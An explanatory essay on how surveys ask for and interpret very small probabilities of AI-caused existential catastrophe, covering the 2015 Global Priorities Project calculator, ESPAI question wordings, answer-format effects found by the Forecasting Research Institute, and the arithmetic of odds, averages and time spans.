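# Estimating the Chance of an AI Catastrophe: How to Ask for, Give and Judge Very Small Probabilities

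## The 2015 menu that stopped at one in ten thousand

For more than a decade, surveys have collected estimates from researchers, forecasters and members of the public of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a similarly severe disaster. The estimates range from zero to near certainty. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can calculate its frequency from past cases. Much of the disagreement also concerns probabilities that people rarely use in daily life, such as one in ten thousand, one in a million or one in a billion.

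A dispute over such figures broke out in August 2015, when the Global Priorities Project, a small research group in Oxford, put a calculator on its website for people thinking of joining AI safety research. It estimated the probability that one more recruit would avert an existential catastrophe. For one question, users estimated, in effect, how likely dangerous superintelligence was within a century, choosing from a drop-down menu that ran from 90% down to 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. Critics objected that the lowest option was far too high. One of them put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million or less, and others wanted one in a billion.

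The terms in that dispute have fairly settled meanings. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt, but a worldwide tyranny that could never end might, even if it killed nobody. Human-level AI can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Superintelligence far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats it as a later step, reached through further improvement once AI is as capable as humans on a wide variety of tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is about effects, a system could meet it while still doing some intellectual work worse than people.

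Popular usage is looser. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, collects published estimates in its *List of p(doom) values*. The list covers AI takeover, but also social collapse after a cyberattack, or the death of a large part of the population from an AI-designed weapon. Many of the people on it give no date.

### What the calculator did with the answer

Besides choosing a risk from the menu, the user estimated how many people would be working on AI safety by the time risky systems arrived, and what percentage of the bad outcomes doubling that workforce would avert. In simplified form, the calculation multiplies the risk by that percentage and divides the result by the number of people added.

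A user might expect a field of 1,000 people and think that doubling it would avert 10% of the bad outcomes. If this user puts the risk at 1%, the doubling lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, and each of the 1,000 newcomers lowers it by one in a million. If the user picks 0.01%, the lowest option on the menu, each newcomer lowers the risk by one in a hundred million. If the menu had offered one in a million and the user had picked it, the reduction per newcomer would have been one in ten billion.

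The calculator's makers used that last number as a benchmark. They reasoned that fewer than ten billion people are alive, and that together these people may have a large influence over the future. Someone whose chance of averting a catastrophe through a safety career is much lower than one in ten billion can therefore probably find a better use for their share of that influence. With the inputs above, a user who believed the risk was one in a billion would fall a thousandfold below the benchmark, but the menu's minimum of one in ten thousand would have placed the same user a hundredfold above it.

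The makers described their method as crude and expected the result to be right only to within a few factors of ten. Early users complained that the inputs were as baffling as the output. The makers agreed that the inputs were hard to estimate but found them more intuitive than the final figure. The Global Priorities Project also planned a fuller model of what extra resources for AI safety would achieve, which would account for diminishing returns and base its parameters partly on expert opinion.

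### Two complaints about one menu

The critics' own complaint was about measurement. A respondent who believes that the chance is one in a million and has to choose from a menu with a floor of 0.01% must either overstate the belief a hundredfold or leave the question blank. Whoever collects the answers then sees a cluster at the floor and cannot tell the person who means one in ten thousand from the person who means one in a billion. (The options on offer can also shift the answers of people who had no fixed figure in mind.)

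The other complaint came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who replied to the critics within days that a claim of one in a million about the next century of technology was wildly overconfident, given how often confident people turn out to be wrong. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, however, defends very low figures. It criticizes the habit of assigning a probability of at least 1%, or even 5%, to an unprecedented disaster merely because disasters orders of magnitude smaller have occurred.

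Both complaints can be right. A longer menu would have recorded the critics' beliefs more accurately, but it wouldn't have made those beliefs any better founded. It would also have helped Alexander's side, because nobody can find out how many respondents are overconfident if the form doesn't offer the answers that would show it.

The menu favoured sceptics. Its lowest option was one in ten thousand, or odds of 9,999 to 1 against a catastrophe, but its highest was 90%, or only 9 to 1 in favour. Someone who thought the chance was 99% had as much reason to complain as someone who wanted to answer one in a million.

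### Arrival, catastrophe and making a difference

Part of the quarrel came from people answering different questions. The critic quoted one in a million for the arrival of human-level AI. The calculator needed the chance that highly capable AI would bring about an existential catastrophe, after allowing for all the safety work that people would do in the meantime. These two quantities are related by a simple product:

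P(arrival and catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe, given arrival)

The last term is a conditional probability, the chance of a catastrophe if the technology arrives. Two people can agree on the product but disagree about the terms, and the product alone doesn't show which term makes it so small. Suppose one person gives arrival a chance of one in a million and thinks disaster would then be certain. Another thinks arrival is as likely as not, and gives disaster two chances in a million if it comes. Both end up at one in a million overall. News of a much more capable AI system should greatly raise the first person's estimate but may hardly change that of the second, who would change their mind on evidence that people cannot control such systems.

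The chance that one person's effort changes the outcome is a third quantity, usually far smaller than the other two. About a week before the quarrel over the menu, Alexander had argued about it with Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox. Matthews was criticising reasoning associated with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had estimated that the future could hold 10⁵² (a 1 followed by 52 zeros) human lives of a century each. If so, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction seems to outweigh any other good deed. Matthews replied that nobody knows how large the reduction is. A $1,000 gift to an AI safety institute might cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives on average, or by so much less that it would save only a small fraction of one life.

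Alexander, in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), put the smaller figure at 10⁻⁶⁶ and answered that no one should ever use such a number. To show how small it is, he imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence. In that second a tornado snatches the researcher up, a meteorite strikes and a terrorist bomb goes off, while a newspaper reports a tied presidential election between Trump and Sanders and the researcher wins the lottery jackpot for the second week running. Multiplying rough probabilities for all these events gave him 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who seriously gives the donation a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of helping must therefore think all these events together are ten times more likely.

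The multiplication assumes that the events are independent, and some of its inputs are guesses, but even errors of several orders of magnitude would not make 10⁻⁶⁶ a reasonable estimate. The argument does not refute the more modest part of Matthews's point, because it doesn't help anyone choose between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁷, and that choice changes the expected number of lives by a factor of a hundred million. It also doesn't show whether safety research would help or harm. Some sceptics feared that the research would do harm by speeding up the development of AI, a possibility that choosing a smaller probability cannot represent.

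A low probability of making a difference is not evidence of a low probability of catastrophe. A person can think an AI disaster is quite likely and that their own influence on it is negligible, as most people presumably do about war.

### What a probability means for an event that can happen only once

A probability for an event in the next hundred years expresses a credence, which is how strongly a person believes a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those years will happen only once, so they have no frequency to measure, as rolls of a die do. There are two common ways to give the credence scale a definite meaning.

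One is the betting rate. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if human-level AI exists by a certain date, and nothing otherwise. Someone with a credence of 20% should gladly buy the ticket for less than $20 and sell it for more. At very low credences, the seller's side is more revealing. Someone who gives a claim a one in a million chance should think it fair to take one cent now for a promise to pay $10,000 if the claim comes true.

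Bets on human extinction are flawed because the winner could not collect. Comparing the risk with a random draw requires no payout. The respondent imagines an urn with 10,000 balls, one of them black, and judges whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than drawing the black ball on the first try. If the catastrophe seems less likely, the respondent imagines an urn with 100,000 balls, then a million, until the two seem equally likely. This gives the answer a definite meaning, but few people have any feel for the difference between the larger urns.

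Under the other reading, giving a claim 1% means expecting about one in a hundred equally well-supported claims to turn out true. A person's probabilities can then be checked even when each claim concerns a single event. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such claims come true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Overconfidence means giving probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than one's record justifies. Econlib (2017), an economics site, reproduced Alexander's calibration chart of his predictions for 2016, which has one line for perfect calibration and another for his actual results.

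Calibration is only part of good forecasting. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day for a picnic.

Forecasting tournaments pool hundreds of questions that each looked unique when they were asked, and the best forecasters are fairly well calibrated across the pool. Whether this carries over to an AI catastrophe is disputed. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction caused by AI is too unlike anything in the past for anyone to infer its odds from earlier cases. If that is right, a person can still hold a credence about it, and the urn still gives that credence a meaning, but there is no set of comparable claims to check the number against.

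### Odds, orders of magnitude and averages

Odds are the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. A probability p corresponds to odds of p to (1 − p), so 90% is 9 to 1.

| Percentage | As "1 in X" | Odds in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 1.1 | 9 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 |

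The last two rows are two orders of magnitude apart, as far apart as 1% and 0.01%, though they differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point and look like the same answer on that scale. Orders of magnitude suit small probabilities better because the consequences of acting on them usually scale with the ratio. Other things being equal, a risk a hundred times as large justifies about a hundred times the spending.

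The choice of scale also affects any summary of a group's answers. Suppose five people answer 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%. The mean is 2.2%, and the median, the middle answer, is 0.1%. The geometric mean is found by writing the answers as powers of ten and averaging the exponents. The exponents are −1, −2, −3, −4 and −6, which average −3.2, so the geometric mean is 10⁻³·², or about 0.06%. A newspaper could therefore report a risk of one in 45 using the mean, or one in 1,600 using the geometric mean.

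The mean depends almost wholly on the highest answer, 10%, and drops to 0.28% without it. The geometric mean gives very small answers great weight, and a single answer of zero would make it zero regardless of the other four. No single average shows how far apart the answers are, or why. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty in AI forecasts, Bates argues for shifting effort from broad questions, such as when AI will be created, to narrower ones, such as the probability that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) turns out to be easy. Bates considers that probability the best early way to tell low-risk worlds from high-risk ones.

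If the fifth person had had to choose 0.01%, the lowest option on the 2015 menu, instead of one in a million, the mean would still have been 2.2% and the median 0.1%, but the geometric mean would have risen from 0.06% to 0.16%.

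## Stating the event and the deadline

In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly warned of human extinction, and estimates from others in the field circulated that autumn. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% but gave no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

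We can't rank the four from least to most worried using these statements. Someone who expects most of the danger to come after the next decade could consistently give both Hubinger's figure and Irving's. Williams's 70% applies only to a world without regulation or a slowdown, and if he gives that world a 10% chance, it adds only 7 percentage points to his overall estimate. Christiano's estimate is for a loss of control, which everybody might survive. To compare such estimates, readers need to know which outcome and causes each one covers, its deadline and its assumptions.

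### The ESPAI questions

The best-documented attempt to test such choices is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. The fourth wave ran in 2024, but Grace (2025) still listed its results as "coming soon" in *FAQ* at the end of October 2025, so the 2023 wave was the latest with published results. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but this is an opinion about policy and can't be converted into a probability.

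For the 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. They had 18,459 working addresses and 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15%. Respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward. To keep the survey short, the team gave each person only some of the questions. For several topics, it also randomly assigned people to different wordings. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from luck, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

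Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction. All three began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the deadline.

| Question | Cause | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
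| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Century | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

### A narrower event with a higher median

The general question covers every catastrophe that fits the control question, as well as deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a virus. Respondents took misuse seriously. Of those who rated a list of worrying scenarios, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern. The general question should therefore have produced higher answers, but its median was half that of the control question.

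Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Rounding also exaggerates the gap. People tend to answer with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other when the share answering 10% or more passes one half. That share was 47% for the general question and 51% for the control question. In samples of this size, chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in ten. But the 2022 wave produced the same two medians, in much smaller groups of 149 and 162 people, so the wording probably has some effect.

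A likely reason is that the control question describes how the disaster would come about. People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a more general one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may also have thought they were estimating the chance of extinction if people could not control advanced AI. This conditional probability could be far higher.

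The deadline made little difference. With a limit of 100 years, the median stayed at 5%, and the share answering 10% or more was six percentage points lower than without a limit. Either researchers expect nearly all of the danger to come within those 100 years, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

### Extinction, disempowerment and mass death

Grace's team chose the phrase about disempowerment because they wanted to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Grace suspects that the share may be low, since some respondents mentioned other outcomes in written comments and AI researchers commonly seem more worried about those. Reporting the result as a 5% chance of extinction would therefore be wrong. People may also have different causes in mind for extinction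 than for a permanent loss of power.

Mass death is a third possible outcome, and a less severe one. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Such a war need not be an existential catastrophe. The word "plausibly" is also vague, because two people who both put the chance at 0.1% could disagree about whether it applies.

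### Assuming that advanced AI arrives

All ESPAI respondents also answered a question conditional on high-level machine intelligence, ESPAI's version of human-level AI, existing at some point. They divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

The general question did not assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, yet its mean estimate was higher, at 16.2%. Dropping that assumption should lower the estimate, if it changes it at all, because a world that never builds high-level machine intelligence is presumably safer from AI. The five-way division may explain some of the difference, since every point that a respondent gives to a good outcome is no longer available for a bad one.

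A single word can also add a condition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general question for the audience of an event at Harvard and added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. Someone who takes "unimpeded" literally leaves out every future in which governments restrain AI, and should give a higher number. But the audience had chosen to come, picked from bands instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the ESPAI respondents. Since people were not randomly assigned to one wording or the other, there is no way to tell how much the extra word contributed.

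### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

A conditional question also needs a definition of the technology, and ESPAI's answers changed greatly with the definition. In the survey, high-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast of the 2023 respondents gave the two milestones very different dates, although they should arrive at about the same time because occupations consist of tasks.

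| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 |

The gap between the 50% dates was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 waves. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving their final date, people who got the question about occupations had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that seems hard to automate may well have led them to give a later final date.

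A second experiment varied whether respondents supplied the probability or the number of years. Half of them gave the probability that machines would be able to do every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. The others gave the number of years until that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second group's. The team did not run this experiment on extinction, but if the effect carries over, asking "how likely by 2050?" will make an AI catastrophe look more remote than asking "by what year does the chance reach 10%?".

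The published dates pool both forms. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes two steps in the pooling, fitting a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then aggregating the distributions. Both steps require judgement. Grace's team fitted gamma distributions, a family of skewed curves, and took their mean.

### The 85% who did not respond

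A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if non-respondents hold the same views as respondents. Grace's team tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They then looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. The median estimate for extinction was 5% in both industry and academia, so the shortage of industry researchers probably matters little. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded less often than average and had a higher median, 10%, so including more of them would, if anything, have raised the overall figure.

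A more direct check shows that people with a special interest in AI risk did not produce the 5% median, even if they were keener to take part. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Among those who had thought about it a lot, it was 9%.

Sceptics may still have stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. Grace thinks few of them left because the survey mentioned extinction, since they could see at most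 three pages and only the third did.

Of the respondents, 58% gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the worst case, all 492 people who left the survey would have given it less, which would lower that share to 49% and the median to just below 5%. This limits how much the people who left could have skewed the result, but there is no such limit for the much larger number who never opened the survey. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of 524 participants from a similar population, which found a lower median of 2% for the extremely bad outcome.

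The difference between 2% and 5% matters, but both are tens of thousands of times higher than one in a million. For the true median in the field to be that low, more than half of the people who did not respond would have to put the chance at one in a million or less. This assumes that respondents who wrote 5% did not mean something far smaller, and whether that is true depends on the answer format. All these answers date from October 2023 or earlier, so they cannot show what researchers think of the AI systems of 2026.

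### Converting between time spans

Estimates with different deadlines can sometimes be brought to a common one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% in every year. The chance of getting through one year is 0.999, and the chance of getting through a hundred in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The risk over the century is the remainder:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

Multiplying a yearly risk of 0.1% by 100 gives a risk of 10% over a century, which is close enough for most purposes. The shortcut fails for larger risks. With a yearly risk of 1%, it gives a 100% chance of catastrophe within a century, but the correct figure is 63%.

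| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The formula 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100) converts a risk P over a century back to a yearly risk. A risk of 5% over a century is about 0.05% a year, or one in 2,000. At very low probabilities, dividing by 100 is accurate, so one in a million over a century is one in a hundred million a year.

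All of this assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, which is doubtful for AI. If the danger is concentrated in the years when people first build systems more capable than themselves, a 5% risk over the century might be about 0.5% a year for one decade and almost nothing before and after. The formula can then be very misleading. It turns Hubinger's 10% risk per decade into 65% over a century, but someone who worries mainly about the next few years could accept the first number and reject the second without inconsistency.

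If the yearly risk stays constant, however small it is, the chance of a catastrophe approaches certainty over a long enough time. A person who answers 5% to ESPAI's general question, which has no deadline, must therefore expect the danger to fade, perhaps because people learn to control AI or because something else ends humanity first.

### From conditional to overall estimates

Converting a conditional estimate into an unconditional one requires a probability that the condition will hold, and it is easy to count a step twice. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The experts estimated about a one in three chance that, if it arrived, it would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

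Scott Alexander multiplied three figures based on this survey: 70% for human-level AI, 50% for a further step from there towards danger, and 10% for a catastrophe. The result was 3.5%. Multiplying probabilities this way works only if each figure is conditional on all the earlier ones and none of the later ones. Müller and Bostrom had told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and then asked about its long-run effect, much as ESPAI did later. The 10% was therefore conditional only on human-level AI and already allowed for the chance that the further step would never happen. Multiplying by 50% counted that chance twice. The corrected product is 70% × 10% = 7%.

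Even the 7% mixes two time spans. If the 70% is the chance that human-level AI arrives this century, the product is the chance that it arrives this century and has catastrophic effects at some point, possibly after 2100. The 10% also covered AI arriving at any date, and a respondent who thinks AI is more dangerous if it arrives sooner would give a higher figure for AI arriving this century.

The estimate also depends on how the technology is defined. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the technology arrives, and the deadline for its arrival is 2047. If the technology is machines that can do all tasks, ESPAI's dates give a 50% chance of arrival by then, so the chance that it arrives in time and leads to catastrophe is 5%. If it is machines that can do all occupations, the chance of arrival is between 10% and 50%, so the combined chance could be as low as 1%.

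### A checklist for a well-stated question

- Define the outcome so that two strangers would agree on whether it had happened. Ask about extinction, permanent disempowerment and mass death separately.
- List the causes that count. Respondents should know, for instance, whether to include a nuclear war that began with a false alarm from an AI system.
- Give a calendar date. "Within the next 100 years" means 2123 in a survey from 2023 and 2126 in one from 2026. Make clear whether the date applies to the arrival of the technology or to the catastrophe.
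- If the question assumes that advanced AI arrives, define it and ask the same people how likely it is to arrive by the date in question.
- Tell respondents whether to allow for the regulation and safety work they expect, or to imagine a world without them.
- Ask for the whole before the part. Someone who has given 5% for all AI causes can then see that 10% for loss of control does not fit, and correct one of the two.
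- Test at least two wordings on randomly chosen groups and publish both results, along with the number of people who opened the survey and left.

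## Choosing how people give their answer

Surveys commonly collect answers through menus, typed percentages, "1 in X" blanks, logarithmic scales or verbal labels. Any of the numerical formats works for someone who thinks the chance is 30%, but someone who thinks it is one in a million may find no option that fits, or may write down a number other than the one they have in mind.

| Answer format | What the respondent does | Likely record of a belief of one in a million |
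|---|---|---|
| Menu | Picks a listed figure | The lowest figure, which was 0.01% on the 2015 menu |
| Typed percentage | Fills in "__%" | 0.0001%, but often 0% or 1% |
| "1 in X" | Fills in X | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Logarithmic scale | Marks a line on which each step is a factor of ten | A mark six steps below certainty |
| Verbal label | Picks a phrase such as "almost no chance" | A phrase that also covers 1% or more |

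### From 5% to one in 15 million

The strongest evidence that the format matters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the participants were either experts on global risks or superforecasters, who had top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about the next few months or years.

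The institute also asked 912 college graduates outside the tournament the extinction questions. When it asked for a percentage, their median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from this sample ten examples of known probabilities. The examples included 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming a US president. Respondents then answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

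| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | The first divided by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The medians were nearly six orders of magnitude lower in the second survey, but the median for AI only went from 40% to 50% of the median for all causes. People seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost no sense of how large any of the dangers is.

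Both the examples and the form of the answer changed between the surveys, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The form alone might lower estimates, because people hear "1 in a million" in talk about lotteries and lightning, while percentages usually describe things that could well happen, such as a candidate winning an election. The examples might also act as an anchor, meaning that people shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Separating the two effects would take four randomly assigned groups, one for each combination of answer form (percentages or "1 in X") and examples (shown or not shown).

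A later test suggests that the examples affect people's answers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that when his team removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only that an AI catastrophe is as unlikely as anything on the list. If so, they were ranking it against the examples, and 1 in 30 million is no better a measure of what they believe than 2% was.

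Examples can also raise an estimate. During the same interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. This is a single case, and Karger did not know whether examples improve estimates on average.

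By September 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An employee, commenting personally below the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the experts' 3% for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% fell by a factor of 1,000, both estimates would be about 1 in 300,000.

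### What people type when they mean "almost never"

Typed percentages are familiar, can be as small as people want, and don't suggest an answer, because the box starts empty. They may also be easier to understand. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) cites a 2009 experiment by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability, such as a 10% chance, than as a frequency, such as 1 time in 10. However, earlier research had suggested the opposite, and both examples describe a chance far larger than one in a million.

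People avoid decimals, which is a problem when they estimate very small chances. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a 2018 survey in which 395 people in the United States typed the percentage chance that humans would die out within 50, 100 and 500 years.

| Answer | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0% | 34% of respondents | 20% | 7% |
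| Between 0% and 1% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Exactly 1% | 19% | 12% | 9% |
| Median estimate | 1% | 5% | 20% |

The box would have accepted 0.0001, but hardly anyone typed a fraction of a percent. Many people who answered 0% were probably rounding down. Taken literally, 0% means extinction is impossible, a far stronger claim than a one-in-a-billion chance. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI systems could have experiences, told respondents that 0% meant an event was certain never to occur. A note like this discourages people from using zero to mean "very unlikely", but they still have to count decimal places to enter a very small probability.

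Answers of 50% have a similar problem. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many people who answer 50% are using the phrase "fifty-fifty" to say that they don't know, rather than giving a probability. If one respondent in ten does this, those answers add five percentage points to the mean. In the 2018 survey, 13% of respondents put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more. They contributed at least 6.5 of the 16 percentage points in the mean, and there is no way to tell how many of them meant that they didn't know.

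The same survey asked people how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the 100-year estimate, the median was 65 and the most common answer was 100. People who reported high confidence could still have been guessing at the number, because someone who types 1% to mean "very unlikely" can be completely sure that extinction is very unlikely without having any view about whether the chance is 1% or one in a million. Unprompted, 49 respondents commented that they rarely or never think about human extinction.

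### Could a researcher's 5% mean one in a million?

If members of the public can go from 5% to one in 15 million, AI researchers who answered 5% in ESPAI may also have meant something much smaller. Grace considered this objection in October 2025 and thought it unlikely to be a big issue. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels they must enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%.

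Other surveys mostly support this. The answers people typed in 2018 cluster at 0% and 1%. In an earlier US poll by the research group Rethink Priorities on extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, although the median was around 15%.

The institute's experiment also weakens Grace's argument less than it seems to. The median for AI extinction was 2%, so at least half of the respondents had answered 2% or less. If those respondents alone had switched to tiny figures, the median would have become tiny even though everyone who had answered more than 2% kept their answer. For extinction from any cause, however, some people who had answered 5% or more probably did switch, since at most half of the sample could have answered less than 5%.

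How much a slip would matter for ESPAI depends on who made it. Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers might be better represented by tiny fractions of a percent. Replacing them would leave the median at 5% and barely change the mean, though it would drastically lower a geometric mean. Slips would matter more among people who answered from 5% up to 10%. On the general question, slightly more than half of the researchers answered less than 10%, so if all of them had meant one in a million, that would be the true median. On the question about loss of control, slightly more than half answered 10% or more, so the median would stay at 10% even if everyone who answered less had meant one in a million.

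Grace adds that a slip would be hard to reconcile with the higher answers. If people who say 5% mean less than 1%, it is unclear what people who say 10% or 50% mean. It would also be strange if many researchers really believed the risk was above 10% and hardly any believed it was about 5%. This is a good argument as long as people mean their high answers literally, but they may not when they say "fifty-fifty". Karger described another possible exception to Rodriguez and Harris. A journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan replied, in Karger's paraphrase, that an optimist would lean towards a low risk, and then put it at maybe 15%. Khan may have meant 15% literally, but the answer shows that a person can give a figure well above 5% to express a lack of alarm.

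Grace knew of only one case of the enormous drop, and said that even if it were widespread, the lower answers would not necessarily be more reliable. The people who picked the lowest number on the list show that the second point is right. The first needs some qualification, because *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* also describes surveys that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017, with a menu of 18 options, six of them below 1%. Greenberg asked two samples of more than 200 people the same question about extinction within 50 years. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.00001%, or one in ten million, in the other. At least half of the second sample must have chosen one in ten million or less, so tiny answers can be popular when people only have to pick them from a list. Those answers need not have come from people who would otherwise have typed 5%. In the survey with typed answers, 58% gave 1%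 or less for the same period, which is enough to produce Greenberg's lower median.

Grace also argues that people who think more about AI risk should come across other small probabilities and lower their estimates, yet the ESPAI respondents who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This is weak evidence because worried people have more reason to think about a danger, so the comparison cannot show how thinking about the danger affects an estimate. Reading about AI also does not give anyone practice in telling one in a thousand from one in a million.

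On this evidence, most of the researchers who wrote 5% probably did not mean one in a million. Some may have meant 1% or 0.1%. To find out, someone would have to give a random half of the researchers a "1 in X" blank and the other half a percentage box, without showing either group any examples.

### Menus suggest some answers and rule out others

A menu is quick to fill in, prevents typing errors and makes answers easy to count. But respondents treat the list as information about which answers are normal. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed this in 1985 by asking German adults how much television they watched each day. One group chose from a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's scale ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". In the first group, 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours,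 compared with 38% in the second. People apparently took the middle of the scale to represent the average viewer and placed themselves relative to it.

Television viewers have some memory of what they watched, but nobody has experienced human extinction, so the options should, if anything, affect answers about extinction more. People are more likely to think that reasonable respondents give very small answers if they see six options below 1% than if the lowest option is 1%.

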